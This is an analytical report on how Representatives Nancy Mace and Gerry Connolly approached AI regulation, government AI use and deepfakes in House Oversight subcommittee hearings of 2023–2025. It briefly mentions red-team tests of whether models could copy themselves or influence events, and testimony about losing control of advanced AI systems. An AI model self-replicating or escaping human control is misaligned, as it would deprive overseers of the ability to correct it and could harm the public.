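# Nancy Mace and Gerry Connolly on AI regulation in the House Oversight cybersecurity subcommittee, 2023–2024

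## The subcommittee, its two leaders and its AI hearings

The US House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity, Information Technology, and Government Innovation held seven public hearings on artificial intelligence (AI) in 2023 and 2024. It was part of the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability, which examines how the federal government works and spends money. Nancy Mace, a Republican from South Carolina, chaired the subcommittee. Gerry Connolly, a Democrat from Virginia, was its ranking member, the senior member from the minority party.

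Mace and Connolly began on friendly terms, but by March 2024 they openly disagreed about President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, as the transcript in the House Oversight Committee's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024) shows. Mace thought part of the order was illegal, while Connolly thought it balanced innovation and risk well. Neither they nor their subcommittee had the power to settle the matter.

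### What the subcommittee could do

The panel was new in 2023. The Oversight Committee had earlier folded a subcommittee on information technology into its subcommittee on government operations, whose incoming chairman was Connolly, according to Inside Cybersecurity's *House OGR eliminates IT subcommittee*. When Republicans took over the House in January 2023, they split government operations in two. Federal News Network reported from a draft of the plan that one half would handle government operations and the federal workforce, and the other half cybersecurity, IT and innovation. So Connolly had already chaired a panel that handled these subjects before Mace took charge of the new one.

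The committee's rules for the 118th Congress (January 2023 to January 2025), printed in the Congressional Record (2023), gave the subcommittee "legislative and oversight jurisdiction" over information security (including cybersecurity and privacy), the management of information technology across the federal government, and government procurement. Oversight jurisdiction let it examine how agencies were doing their jobs, and legislative jurisdiction let it work on bills. The committee's national security subcommittee had only oversight jurisdiction.

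A bill reached the subcommittee if James Comer, the Kentucky Republican who chaired the full committee, referred it there. The subcommittee could then hold hearings on it, mark it up (debate and amend the text) and report it back to the full committee. In practice, the full committee seems to have done the markups itself. *Activities of the Committee on Oversight and Accountability* (2025), the House Oversight Committee's official account of the two years, lists business meetings at which the full committee approved the AI Training Expansion Act in July 2023 and the Federal AI Governance and Transparency Act in March 2024. That list includes no separate markup by Mace's subcommittee.

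The subcommittee, like any congressional panel, could not regulate AI companies itself. A bill becomes law only if both chambers pass it and the president signs it (or Congress overrides a veto), and an agency acting under that law usually writes the rules companies must follow. The subcommittee's remit was also mostly the government's own computers, data and contracts. A bill requiring AI developers to test their models, for example, would probably have gone to another committee, most likely House Energy and Commerce, whose *Rules of the Committee on Energy and Commerce* (2023) list the regulation of interstate and foreign communications among its subjects. The word "privacy" in the Oversight rules leaves only a little room to argue for a broader remit.

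The subcommittee could still question witnesses in public, but that power was also limited. Under the committee's rules, Comer, not Mace, had the authority to issue subpoenas, so on her own she could invite a witness but not compel one to appear. For a July 2023 hearing on the Defense Department's failed attempt to replace its travel payment system, the subcommittee asked for a Senate-confirmed under secretary. The department sent a career employee instead, and by the House Oversight Committee's account he could not answer questions from members of either party. Members could also send written questions after a hearing, and the committee's subcommittees together collected more than 1,130 written responses this way over the two years.

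### The chair and the ranking member

Mace called the hearings, announced their subjects and presided over them. She opened each one with a statement, recognized members to speak and ruled on whether questions were relevant, and she could extend members' time beyond the usual five minutes. But she needed Comer's approval for each hearing date. Comer had also appointed her, and he directed the subcommittee's majority staff and could remove a bill from the subcommittee.

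Connolly had fewer powers. Under the rules printed in the Congressional Record, he could make an opening statement, decide the seniority order in which Democrats asked questions, and supply background on witnesses the minority requested. He could not call a hearing himself. A hearing's topic and title are therefore better evidence of Mace's views, and perhaps Comer's, than of Connolly's. What he said during the hearings is a more reliable guide to his own views.

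That doesn't mean Mace left him out. At the first hearing, on March 8, 2023, Connolly thanked her for "reaching out on a bipartisan basis" about the agenda and said he wished that more committees worked that way. The transcript in the House Oversight Committee's *Advances in AI* (2023) also has him recalling that they had met US cyber officials together at the Munich Security Conference. He hoped that they could "make music together over the next two years." Mace replied that she hoped so too, and that cybersecurity was one of the few areas where Congress had managed to be "bipartisan and not crazy." (She had just read out an opening statement written by ChatGPT, and had revealed this only at the end.)

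Mace and Connolly had already worked together in the previous Congress, when they joined Ro Khanna, a California Democrat who later sat on the subcommittee with them, to introduce the Quantum Computing Cybersecurity Preparedness Act in April 2022. The bill addressed the risk that future quantum computers could break encryption that protects government data. Much of that encryption relies on mathematical problems that ordinary computers cannot solve in any useful time, but a powerful enough quantum computer could solve some of them. *As Quantum Computing Advances, Khanna, Connolly, Mace Introduce Bill* (2022), a press release from Khanna's office, warned that adversaries were believed to be collecting encrypted data already so that they could read it once they had such a machine. The release called this "steal now, decrypt later."

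As introduced, the bill required the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to assess critical systems and prioritize moving them to new encryption, starting a year after the government's standards body issued standards for it. OMB would also have to send Congress a strategy, an estimate of the funding needed and yearly progress reports. The final law was broadly similar. Inside Privacy's *President Biden Signs Quantum Computing Cybersecurity Preparedness Act* describes an inventory of vulnerable federal technology, a plan for migrating it, and reports to Congress on progress and funding.

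The Quantum Computing Cybersecurity Preparedness Act drew little opposition. The House first passed it in July 2022, the Senate amended it in December, and the House accepted the Senate's version 420 to 3, according to LegiScan's *Quantum Computing Cybersecurity Preparedness Act* (2022). Biden signed it on December 21, 2022. Google and IBM were among its endorsers.

Mace said in the announcement that "we must take preemptive steps" to keep bad actors from misusing quantum computers. By 2024 she was urging Congress to go slowly on AI and "first do no harm." I don't think these positions contradict each other much, because the quantum law placed duties on federal agencies and none on private companies.

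Connolly had worked on federal technology for longer. He co-wrote the Federal Information Technology Acquisition Reform Act of 2014, which gave agencies' chief information officers more say over technology spending. The trade publication MeriTalk titled its obituary of him *House Oversight Leader, Fed Tech Champion Gerry Connolly Dies at 75*. In March 2023 he reminded the subcommittee that AI was not entirely new to the Oversight Committee. In the previous Congress, its members had approved a bill on AI training and another on the oversight of AI in counterterrorism, both with votes from both parties.

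### The hearings

The subcommittee held 19 hearings in the 118th Congress. Seven were about AI or deepfakes, which are images, video or audio made or altered with AI to show something that did not happen.

| Date | Title |
|---|---|
| March 8, 2023 | Advances in AI: Are We Ready For a Tech Revolution? |
| September 14, 2023 | How are Federal Agencies Harnessing Artificial Intelligence? |
| November 8, 2023 | Advances in Deepfake Technology |
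| December 6, 2023 | White House Policy on AI |
| January 17, 2024 | Toward an AI-Ready Workforce |
| March 12, 2024 | Addressing Real Harm Done by Deepfakes |
| March 21, 2024 | White House Overreach on AI |

The title of the second deepfake hearing differs slightly between two House Oversight Committee documents. *Mace Announces Second Hearing on Deepfakes* (2024) uses "Caused by", while the official transcript, *Addressing Real Harm Done by Deepfakes* (2024), uses "Done by".

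A looser count could include an eighth hearing, "Using Cutting-Edge Technologies to Keep America Safe", held on June 22, 2023. The subcommittee looked at AI alongside robotics and other tools for soldiers, police and border officers.

Five of the seven AI hearings took place in the five months after Biden signed his executive order on AI. The subcommittee held no more AI hearings in 2024. Its four remaining meetings that year were on Chinese cyberattacks, labor agreements in federal construction, overlapping cybersecurity regulations and unidentified anomalous phenomena (UFOs). The record of what Mace and Connolly said about AI in the subcommittee therefore covers just over a year, and most of it dates from the second half of that period.

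### The policies under discussion

Four federal documents come up repeatedly in the hearings. Two of them gave instructions to agencies, and the other two were voluntary.

Executive Order 14110, which Biden signed on October 30, 2023, was the broadest. Connolly said it directed more than 50 federal agencies to take more than 100 actions. Most of its instructions were for the government itself, but one part used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law on supplies for national defense, to require reports from AI developers. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

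The OMB guidance turned parts of that order into instructions for agencies that use, build or buy AI. OMB published a draft in November 2023 and the final version on March 28, 2024, a week after the subcommittee's last AI hearing. The guidance that Mace, Connolly and their witnesses discussed was therefore the draft.

The White House published the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022 as a statement of principles for automated systems, including protection from discrimination, privacy, and the chance to reach a human being when a system fails. It created no legal duties. In March 2024 Connolly described safety commitments from Amazon, Google, OpenAI and other companies as part of the Blueprint, but the companies made those commitments separately, in July 2023.

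The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the standards body within the Commerce Department, published the AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It is a voluntary guide for identifying, measuring and reducing the risks of an AI system. The framework had some appeal across party lines. At the March 21 hearing, Connolly quoted an earlier witness, invited by the Republicans, who wanted the government to base its own approach to risk on the framework.

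### After the 118th Congress

Connolly left the subcommittee role to become ranking member of the full Oversight Committee. He ran for the post after the November 2024 elections against Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez of New York and, as The Hill put it, "prevailed easily." He had announced shortly before that he had esophageal cancer. On April 28, 2025, he said that the cancer had returned and that he would step down as ranking member and not run again, according to E&E News' *Northern Virginia Rep. Gerry Connolly dies at 75*. He died on May 21, 2025.

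The subcommittee kept its name in the next Congress, and Ballotpedia's *United States House of Representatives Committee on Oversight and Government Reform* lists Mace as its chair for that term as well. She ran for governor of South Carolina instead of seeking a fourth House term and lost in June 2026, finishing fifth, according to The Island News's *Retired Navy admiral, Charleston attorney advance in SC's 1st District runoffs*. In November 2026 voters elected Nancy Lacore, a Democrat and retired Navy admiral, to succeed her. Mace's term runs until January 3, 2027, according to SenGov's *Representative Nancy Mace* (2025), so she was still a member of Congress in early December 2026.

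## Regulating AI companies and competing with China

Mace and Connolly both wanted the United States to stay ahead in AI. Mace favored light-touch regulation, which relies on existing law and adds new rules only for specific harms that it doesn't cover, though she acknowledged that some new laws were necessary. Connolly was more open to legally binding rules, but he rarely gave specifics and acknowledged that regulation could slow innovation. They disagreed most sharply over the requirement in Biden's executive order that developers of the most powerful AI systems report to the government.

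### Mace: from a chatbot's speech to "first do no harm"

ChatGPT wrote the strongest call for regulation in any of Mace's opening statements. On March 8, 2023, she told the subcommittee that the country needed "a clear legal framework" to hold companies accountable for what their AI systems did, and then disclosed that the chatbot had written her statement up to that point.

Mace's words that afternoon, in the House Oversight Committee transcript, are more cautious than the call for a legal framework and are better evidence of her position, so the call shouldn't be treated as a position she later abandoned. She asked Eric Schmidt, the former Google executive, how to make AI safe and transparent "without stifling innovation." She asked Aleksander Mądry, a computer scientist at MIT, whether AI could endanger humanity's existence. Mądry was more worried about companies that cared only about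 profit, and said they had to accept some responsibilities. Mace agreed and suggested that AI could put the divisive effects of social media "on steroids," but she never repeated the call for a legal framework.

She also predicted that within five years, if it wasn't happening already, "AI will be programming AI." That was already coming true by September 2025, when Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, told the subcommittee that AI systems were good at coding and had begun writing their own algorithms (House Oversight Committee, *Shaping Tomorrow*, 2025).

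Biden had signed his order by the hearing of December 6, 2023, and Mace was fairly relaxed about it. In the House Oversight Committee's *White House Policy on AI* (2024), the transcript of that hearing, she noted that the president had used "extraordinary emergency powers" to make companies disclose powerful new systems and share safety test results, but she did not call this illegal. She stressed that the order "for the most part" told agencies to deal with particular high-risk uses of AI, "as opposed to regulating the technology itself." A rule on uses might cover software that screens job applicants, for example, while a rule on the technology would cover the underlying model regardless of its use. She presumably said "for the most part" because the reporting requirement applied to the models themselves.

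Mace ended that hearing by arguing that Congress should work out how existing laws apply to AI before considering new ones. She noted that making bioweapons was already illegal and asked why AI would be any different. One answer is that a ban on bioweapons doesn't give the government a way to find out whether a new model makes them easier to build. She also called on industry to lead in defining ethical AI.

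Mace's tone was much harsher on March 21, 2024. She said Biden's use of the Defense Production Act "appears to be executive overreach and, quite frankly, illegal." Congress, by contrast, was taking a "first do no harm" approach, she said. She argued that anti-discrimination and consumer protection laws already applied to AI, and that lawmakers should close gaps where they found them, as she had tried to do with a bill on AI-altered pornography.

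Mace still wanted to rely on existing law and worried about stifling innovation and losing to China, but her judgment of the order had changed since December. Since then, the 90-day deadline for the Commerce Department to impose the reporting rule had passed, and 20 state attorneys general had written to the department to object. Mace cited their letter straight after calling the rule illegal, and thanked South Carolina's attorney general for signing it, so it probably had some influence on her. However, she said she was glad of the order's provisions on hiring AI experts and buying AI from private companies.

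### Connolly: from doubting Congress to defending the president

Connolly doubted from the beginning that Congress would regulate AI quickly. In March 2023 he reminded Mądry that lawmakers had let social media entrepreneurs gain enormous power with hardly any interference, and asked why AI would turn out differently. "I wouldn't bet the farm on any kind of rapid regulatory regime," he said.

Connolly still thought some rules were necessary. Schmidt had given what he called a "cynical answer" about Europe, that it would lead in regulation and therefore in nothing else. At the end of the hearing, Connolly replied that there had to be "guidelines and guideposts," and that Americans might learn from the Europeans, even if only what to avoid.

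In December 2023 Connolly said that clear "rules of the road" would build public trust and protect users' security and privacy, and he praised the executive order as a way of providing them. In March 2024 he repeated a line from Rumman Chowdhury, a Harvard fellow who had testified in December, that "brakes help you drive faster," meaning that companies and their customers will adopt AI more readily if they trust the safeguards.

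Connolly also made his main argument for Biden's executive order at the March 2024 hearing. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, had testified that Biden was usurping Congress. Connolly answered that when one branch of government fails to act, it "creates a vacuum that almost demands the others act," depending on how urgent the matter is. He said the current Congress was "not a serious Congress." By his count, Congress had enacted about 100 laws in the first session of the previous Congress but only 31 in the current one, and half of those named post offices. None of the 28 AI bills that Chilson had mentioned had become law.

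Connolly's argument follows from what he had predicted a year earlier, but it addresses the need for the order, while the objection was about the president's authority to issue it. William Timmons, a South Carolina Republican, replied that Congress's slowness did not give the president the right to legislate, though he admitted that Congress needed to "get our act together." Connolly called himself a big champion of legislative prerogatives, but he offered no test for when a president may act where Congress has not.

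At these three hearings, Connolly did not propose a binding duty of his own for private developers. The only bill he announced, in March 2024, was about helping civil servants use AI. When he warned about AI going "unregulated and unchecked," his example was child sexual abuse images in training data, but the remedies he described were the order's instructions to agencies, the nonbinding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights and companies' voluntary commitments. He didn't mention the Defense Production Act. He defended the order as a whole and left a witness to address its one contested duty on developers. This covers his remarks at the hearings, not every bill he sponsored or written question he sent.

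In December, Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, recommended a mandatory system for reporting harms from AI, similar to those for medical devices and cybersecurity. Kate Goodloe of BSA, a software trade association, asked Congress to legislate safeguards for companies that develop or deploy high-risk AI. Connolly questioned both of them about how agencies manage technology, a subject he had worked on for years. He asked Ho which official an agency's AI chief should report to, and he asked Goodloe whether the standards body NIST was the right place for AI work.

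### What the reporting rule required

Section 4.2 of the order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies developing "potential dual-use foundation models" and from anyone with a very large computing cluster. Hammond, the economist, told the December 2023 hearing that the order defined these models narrowly, to include those that could help produce biological agents or cyber weapons. He thought requiring reports from their developers was a reasonable exception to leaving software unregulated.

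| Who had to report | What they had to report | Threshold until Commerce set its own |
|---|---|---|
| Companies developing, or demonstrating an intent to develop, potential dual-use foundation models | Training activities and plans; who owns and holds the model weights; security measures; results of safety tests | More than 10^26 operations in training, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data |
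| Anyone acquiring, developing or possessing a potential large-scale computing cluster | The cluster's existence, location and total computing power | Machines in one data center, with links faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second |

Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model, so the government wanted to know how companies were guarding them. The safety tests were "red-team" tests, in which people try to make a system do something dangerous. NIST was to write guidance on these tests, and until it did, companies had to report any they had run on whether a model could make biological weapons easier to obtain, find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, or copy itself.

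An operation here is a single calculation, such as one multiplication. A common rule of thumb puts the cost of training a language model at about six operations for every parameter (an adjustable number in the model) and every token (a word or part of a word) in the training text:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training a model with one trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10^12 × 15 × 10^12, or 9 × 10^25, operations, which is just below the threshold of 10^26. With 17 trillion tokens, the total would be 1.02 × 10^26, and the company would have to report. A cluster at the threshold of 10^20 operations per second could in theory perform 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or just under 12 days. In practice it would take longer, because clusters don't run at their theoretical maximum.

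Section 4.2 required companies to provide information but did not require them to get permission before training or releasing a model. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that developers would still read the order as a signal to seek permission first.

Mace said in March 2024 that companies had to notify the government if they were "even considering" a new AI system. This was an exaggeration, but it had some basis. The order covered companies "developing or demonstrating an intent to develop" a model, and considering something does not demonstrate an intent to do it. But companies did have to report "planned activities," so the duty could begin before training. Section 4.2 also left unclear what would count as demonstrating intent. The interim threshold referred to a model that "was trained" with more than 10^26 operations, which is hard to apply to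 a model that exists only as a plan.

Chilson testified that no existing model was thought to meet the threshold when the order came out, but he had heard that some companies received requests for information in mid-December. He suspected that the order's wording about intent prompted the requests. He also feared that companies would keep their models artificially small to avoid reporting.

Two of Mace's other descriptions went further than the order's text. She said companies had to share their secrets "on a daily basis," but the order's wording was "on an ongoing basis." She also asked whether developers should hand over all their test results and test data, including on politics and religion. The order covered the results of relevant red-team tests, not all test data, though its category of influencing "real or virtual events" was vague enough to include some political material.

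Mace's concern about security was stronger. The rule would have gathered the locations of the country's largest AI clusters, and details of how companies protected their models, at the Commerce Department. She pointed out that hackers had broken into Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo's email account the year before. When she asked whether the department could keep the data from China, Chilson and Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said no. Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution said yes but did not explain why.

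### Was it legal?

Utah Attorney General Sean Reyes led the 20-state letter to Raimondo. The signers argued that the Defense Production Act lets a president order the production of materials for military defense, but not supervise the development of a new technology through mandatory testing and reporting. They said only Congress could grant that power.

They also objected, in a passage of the letter quoted by Fox News, that federal control over AI could serve "political ends," such as censoring answers in the name of fighting disinformation. All 20 signers were Republicans, according to the State AG Report. One was from Virginia, Connolly's state.

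Chilson made the legal case to the subcommittee in more detail. He argued that the United States already led the world in AI, so the Act had no threatened supply to protect. Even if the supply had been threatened, he said, making companies file reports would not produce more AI. He also argued that the Act could not be used to bypass Congress while it was still considering bills. When Tim Burchett, a Tennessee Republican, asked what goods the order directed companies to produce, Chilson answered, "Documents containing highly sensitive commercial and cybersecurity information."

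Turner Lee was the only witness to defend the rule. She said the Act applied to just a few parts of the order, that the goal was accountability for high-stakes systems, and that Biden had used the Act only because Congress had not legislated. Like Connolly's vacuum argument, her defense explains why a president might want the power but does not establish whether the Act gives it to him. Thierer said he had seen no answer from the administration to the questions in the attorneys general's letter.

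A better defense was available. Section 4.2 states its purpose as ensuring "the continuous availability of safe, reliable, and effective AI," including for national defense. On this reading, an AI system that the military cannot trust is not available to it, and test results help show which systems it can trust. Section 705 of the Act also lets the government collect information from companies, and the Commerce Department had long used it to survey defense suppliers. Nobody brought this up at the hearing, and Thierer told Burchett that he knew of no case in which the government had used the Act to extract information. Section 705 weakens the claim that the Act is only about ordering production, but it doesn't settle the dispute, since a survey of suppliers differs from continuing reports on safety tests.

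### The same rival, different conclusions

Mace and Connolly both saw China as the main competitor and thought a Chinese lead in AI would be dangerous. Mace cited this danger as a reason not to burden American companies. She said in December 2023 that holding back innovation at home would not stop China, and that if the United States fell behind, "all other risks seem tame by comparison." In March 2024 she added that reporting requirements could scare off new developers or drive them abroad.

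Mace's main example was an American company that photographs the whole Earth every day with more than 200 satellites. AI had cut the time it needed to find an object in those images from hours or days to minutes or hours. This shows that AI is useful for defense, but not that the reporting rule would have slowed the company down. Mace did not claim that the company's systems came near the rule's threshold.

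Connolly first proposed competing with China through public spending. In March 2023 he called for an effort like the race to the moon in AI, quantum computing, cybersecurity and 5G. He said that if China dominated those fields, "the future is theirs." In December he cited $140 million from the National Science Foundation for seven AI research institutes. He also reminded Eric Burlison, a Missouri Republican who wanted a hands-off approach, that federal research had produced the internet and GPS.

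Connolly also argued that the United States had to lead in governing AI or risk ceding control to its adversaries. He said that China requires its AI companies to uphold "core Socialist values" and that national rules of this kind would influence how AI develops. But he did not explain how a domestic reporting requirement would shape AI in other countries, which don't have to copy American rules. He mentioned that the world's top five AI companies were American and that private investors had put $249 billion into AI over ten years. This happened with few AI-specific rules, which fits Mace's argument at least as well as his.

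Another part of the order, which neither Mace nor Connolly discussed, dealt more directly with foreign rivals. It told Commerce to use a separate emergency power to propose rules requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large AI models on their machines. Hammond had warned in December that China could get around limits on chip exports by renting computing power in Singapore and elsewhere. The rules would at least have revealed some of those rentals.

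### After the order

President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Connolly's view of the revocation is unclear because he made all his remarks about the order at these hearings before the revocation, and by then he had moved to the full committee. His defense of the order in 2024 suggests that he would have objected.

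Executive Order 14409, issued in 2026, includes some similar tasks. According to the Congressional Research Service, it relies on voluntary oversight of the most advanced models and does not require licenses or advance approval. The earlier order did not require licenses either, but it did require reports.

Mace returned to the subject on September 17, 2025, when Shontel Brown of Ohio was the subcommittee's new ranking member. According to the House Oversight Committee transcript, Mace compared the AI race to those for space and nuclear technology and said that if the United States led, it would "shape the standards, the ethics, and the economic benefits" of AI. Connolly had made a similar argument in December 2023, but he had also called for federal regulatory frameworks, which Mace did not.

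Mace's fears had grown. She asked Hammond when AI would start creating its own AI, and said people in the industry had estimated 1,000 or 2,000 days. Hammond was most concerned about losing control of AI systems or of how widely powerful ones spread. Mace pictured AI that could hack "every system, every grid everywhere" at once. Hammond also urged the government to monitor the most advanced models in real time so it would know what was coming. The reports under Biden's order could have served a similar purpose, but Mace asked Hammond about energy and chips instead.

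Mace was more open to restricting American companies when it came to chips. She asked how to keep advanced chips out of China and whether the House had a version of a Senate bill that would give American buyers first refusal on chips bound for China, though she didn't endorse the bill. Export controls are binding rules on American companies, so her interest in them suggests that she objected less to regulation itself than to rules she thought would help China.

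She also discussed state AI laws. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 that July against a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, according to JURIST's *Attorneys general warn against blocking state AI regulation* (2025). Kinsey Fabrizio, president of the Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, asked the subcommittee to revive the idea as a ten-year pause on enforcing such laws. Mace said states' rights had to be balanced against innovation. She called AI "a Federal issue because it is commerce across state lines," and said a patchwork of state rules made it hard for companies to operate.

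Mace's September remarks supported federal authority over AI, but she did not explicitly back the ten-year pause or say which federal rules should replace the state ones. Turner Lee, testifying again, replied that states were experimenting with ways to protect consumers and that it was too early to stop them. The National Law Review reported that on December 11, 2025, Trump ordered the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws that conflicted with his administration's policy. Mace's remarks are compatible with that order, but she made them three months earlier, so they are not an endorsement of it.

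## Government use of AI, civil liberties and deepfakes

Mace and Connolly agreed more about the government's own use of AI than about rules for private developers. Both wanted federal agencies to adopt AI, train their staff to use it, and guard against bias and invasions of privacy. Mace stressed possible savings and the Biden administration's missed deadlines, while Connolly stressed workers, discrimination and money for technology. Both also wanted new laws against pornographic deepfakes. They disagreed most about disinformation. Mace worried about officials policing speech, and Connolly worried about Republicans investigating the people who study fakes.

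### Savings, jobs and missed deadlines

Mace made her case on September 14, 2023, to three administration officials: Arati Prabhakar, the president's science adviser; Craig Martell, the Defense Department's AI chief; and Eric Hysen, chief information officer of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). According to the transcript in the House Oversight Committee's *How Are Federal Agencies Harnessing Artificial Intelligence?* (2024), she cited a Deloitte estimate that automating federal employees' tasks could eventually save up to $41 billion a year in labor. She also cited a study by the IBM Center for The Business of Government and the Partnership for Public Service that identified 130,000 federal positions AI would probably affect, including 20,000 tax examiners and agents at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS).

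She then questioned whether the IRS needed to hire tens of thousands of people when AI might replace much of its current staff's work. The figures don't support that suggestion, because the $41 billion was an upper estimate with no date, and AI can affect a job without eliminating it. Mace herself had just said that automation would free employees for "higher order work." If it does, the government gets more done but doesn't necessarily spend less on salaries.

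Connolly also liked the idea of cutting costs. He praised agencies that were using chatbots to answer the public and mentioned a Postal Service trial of autonomous vehicles. But he listed lost jobs among AI's risks, and in March 2024 he said that AI "must empower workers, not replace them." Neither he nor Mace said at either hearing what an agency should do when a system can perform most of an employee's job.

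Hysen gave the hearing an example of AI supporting an employee's decision. A DHS model flagged a suspicious pattern in a car's crossing history at the San Ysidro border post in California. An officer looked at the alert and sent the car for a second inspection, which turned up nearly 60 kilograms of fentanyl. The example shows how a person can keep the final decision, but one success is little evidence of the model's accuracy, and Hysen did not say how many innocent drivers it had flagged.

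Mace's complaint about deadlines was stronger than her argument about the IRS. The AI in Government Act of December 2020 required OMB to tell agencies how to buy and use AI, and the Office of Personnel Management to work out how many federal employees had AI skills and how many more the government needed. Mace said that OMB was more than two years late and the personnel office more than a year late. When she asked Prabhakar why the guidance had stalled, Prabhakar called it a priority and said, "We will get there." OMB published its draft in November 2023.

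Mace also criticized the AI use case inventories, the public lists of AI applications that agencies had to publish under an executive order from the first Trump administration. Researchers at Stanford had found that many agencies had posted no inventory and that others had left out important systems, such as a significant facial recognition program at DHS. Such omissions make AI systems harder to challenge, because people don't know agencies are using them. Prabhakar did not dispute the criticism and called the inventories "very much work in progress."

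The House Oversight Committee's *Hearing Wrap Up* (2023), the Republican majority's summary, called the administration "delinquent." Connolly instead applauded the administration for taking steps toward transparency and did not mention the late guidance or the missing entries. He asked the officials no questions aloud but sent written ones to Prabhakar and Martell. He did say the committee had to hold agencies accountable for deciding "whether and when AI is right for their mission."

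### Bills on training and federal use

The clearest product of their agreement was the AI Training Expansion Act, H.R. 4503, which Mace introduced with Connolly in July 2023. OMB already had to offer AI training to employees who buy goods and services for the government. The bill would have extended that training to federal managers, introducing them to AI's practical benefits and privacy risks, according to the summary in LegiStorm's *H.R. 4503, AI Training Expansion Act of 2023* (2023). The training might have helped managers ask better questions before adopting a system, but an introductory course would not have supplied the specialists needed to build or test one.

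The Congressional Budget Office estimated in *H.R. 4503, AI Training Expansion Act of 2023* (2023) that the bill would cost $5 million through 2028. The full Oversight Committee approved it 39 to 2, according to ProPublica's *H.R.4503* (2023). The bill seems to have gone no further. The bill tracker in FYI's *AI Training Expansion Act of 2023* (2023) lists no action after the committee vote, and the bill expired with that Congress in January 2025.

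Mace and Ro Khanna sponsored the SEARCH Act, which Khanna described as requiring agencies to use AI to improve the search functions on their websites. In September 2023, Mace said she was developing legislation to make agencies' use of AI effective, safe and transparent. In March 2024, the full committee approved the Federal AI Governance and Transparency Act, which had a similar aim, but it did not become law.

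That month, Connolly promised his own bill to "responsibly" accelerate civil servants' use of AI. He did not describe its provisions, so it is hard to say how it would have differed from the training bill. He also called for Congress to invest in educating AI workers.

At the same hearing, Connolly attacked a spending bill that gave no new money to the Technology Modernization Fund (he called it the "technology management fund"), which helps agencies replace old computer systems. He had worked with Will Hurd, a Texas Republican, to create the fund. In the House Oversight Committee transcript, he pointed out that it could help protect the databases that critics of Biden's executive order feared would be hacked. This was a good reply to Mace, who had just asked whether the Commerce Department could keep AI companies' secrets safe, though it did not answer her objection to collecting those secrets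 in the first place.

### Bias, privacy and speech

In September 2023 Mace and Connolly both warned that government AI could be biased and invade people's privacy. Mace spoke in general terms, except when she criticized the missing facial recognition entry. Connolly cited faulty facial recognition and the opaque algorithms some courts use in sentencing as examples of automated systems that can perpetuate bias. He also recalled that Elijah Cummings, the committee's late chairman, had focused on facial recognition. Connolly's preferred remedy was the nonbinding Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights.

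One source of such bias is training data. If a facial recognition system learns mostly from pictures of white faces, for example, it may make more mistakes with everyone else. Ayanna Pressley, a Massachusetts Democrat, said at the March 21, 2024, hearing that "unrepresentative data" magnifies human biases. Tools meant to protect people can have the same flaw. Spencer Overton, a law professor at George Washington University, had told the subcommittee in November 2023 that in early studies, deepfake detectors made more errors on videos of people of color.

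Republicans also worried about AI in law enforcement. Clay Higgins of Louisiana, a former police officer who joined the September hearing as a guest, said he strongly opposed the government using AI to enforce laws and regulations. He asked Hysen whether AI would dull officers' instincts. Hysen answered that it only supported officers' decisions, and Higgins said that was the answer he had hoped for.

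By March 2024 Mace was most concerned about speech. Biden's order listed disinformation among the harms that irresponsible AI could make worse, and she asked the witnesses whether the government should be the "ultimate arbiter" of what counts as disinformation. The Republicans' three witnesses said no, while Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution said yes, provided that civil society and industry took part. Mace cited Hunter Biden's laptop, which former intelligence officials had publicly linked to Russian disinformation, as an example of how officials could get this wrong.

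The laptop is a reason to distrust official judgments about what is true. But the line Mace quoted from the order only named disinformation as a danger, and did not give anyone the power to decide what counts as disinformation. Her question about whether developers should hand over test data on politics and religion led to a more specific worry. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute said officials could use such data to put informal pressure on companies over speech, and Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute feared that people would stop using AI to say things the government might dislike. Turner Lee replied that they were confusing surveillance with holding developers of high-stakes systems accountable. Nobody gave an example of officials using the order this way, but it was less than five months old.

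On March 12, 2024, Connolly accused fellow House members of obstructing work against deepfakes, according to the House Oversight Committee transcript. He mainly criticized Jim Jordan, the Ohio Republican who led a House inquiry into the "weaponization" of the federal government. Jordan had recently subpoenaed the National Science Foundation for documents on its research into detecting deepfakes. Members of his panel had also accused the federal cybersecurity agency, CISA, of colluding with technology companies to censor opinions.

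Mace and Connolly could both have been right, because the government can pay for research into whether someone has altered a video without deciding which political claims are true. The difficulty comes when an agency passes its conclusions to a social media company, which may then remove posts. Jordan's panel objected to this kind of contact. Neither Mace nor Connolly proposed a rule for it at the AI hearings.

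Connolly returned to the government's use of AI in 2025, after moving to the full committee. He wrote letters about how the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting body, was using AI at federal agencies.

### What the deepfake hearings covered

Mace and Connolly described much the same harms at the two deepfake hearings, in November 2023 and March 2024. In the House Oversight Committee's *Advances in Deepfake Technology* (2024), both mentioned a fake video of Ukraine's president telling his troops to lay down their arms. Connolly added that scammers were using AI to copy people's voices. But both spent more time on pornography. In March, Connolly cited a 2023 study that found that 98 percent of deepfake videos online were pornographic and that women were the subjects of 99 percent of those.

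Dorota Mani, a mother from New Jersey, told the March hearing that boys at her daughter's high school had used AI to make nude images of girls in their class. She said the school had announced the victims' names over the intercom and suspended one boy for a day. Mace said a classmate had raped her when she was 16. Mace had also recently learned that someone appeared to have secretly recorded more than a dozen women in her district, and she said the past hundred days had taught her how weak the country's laws on such recordings were.

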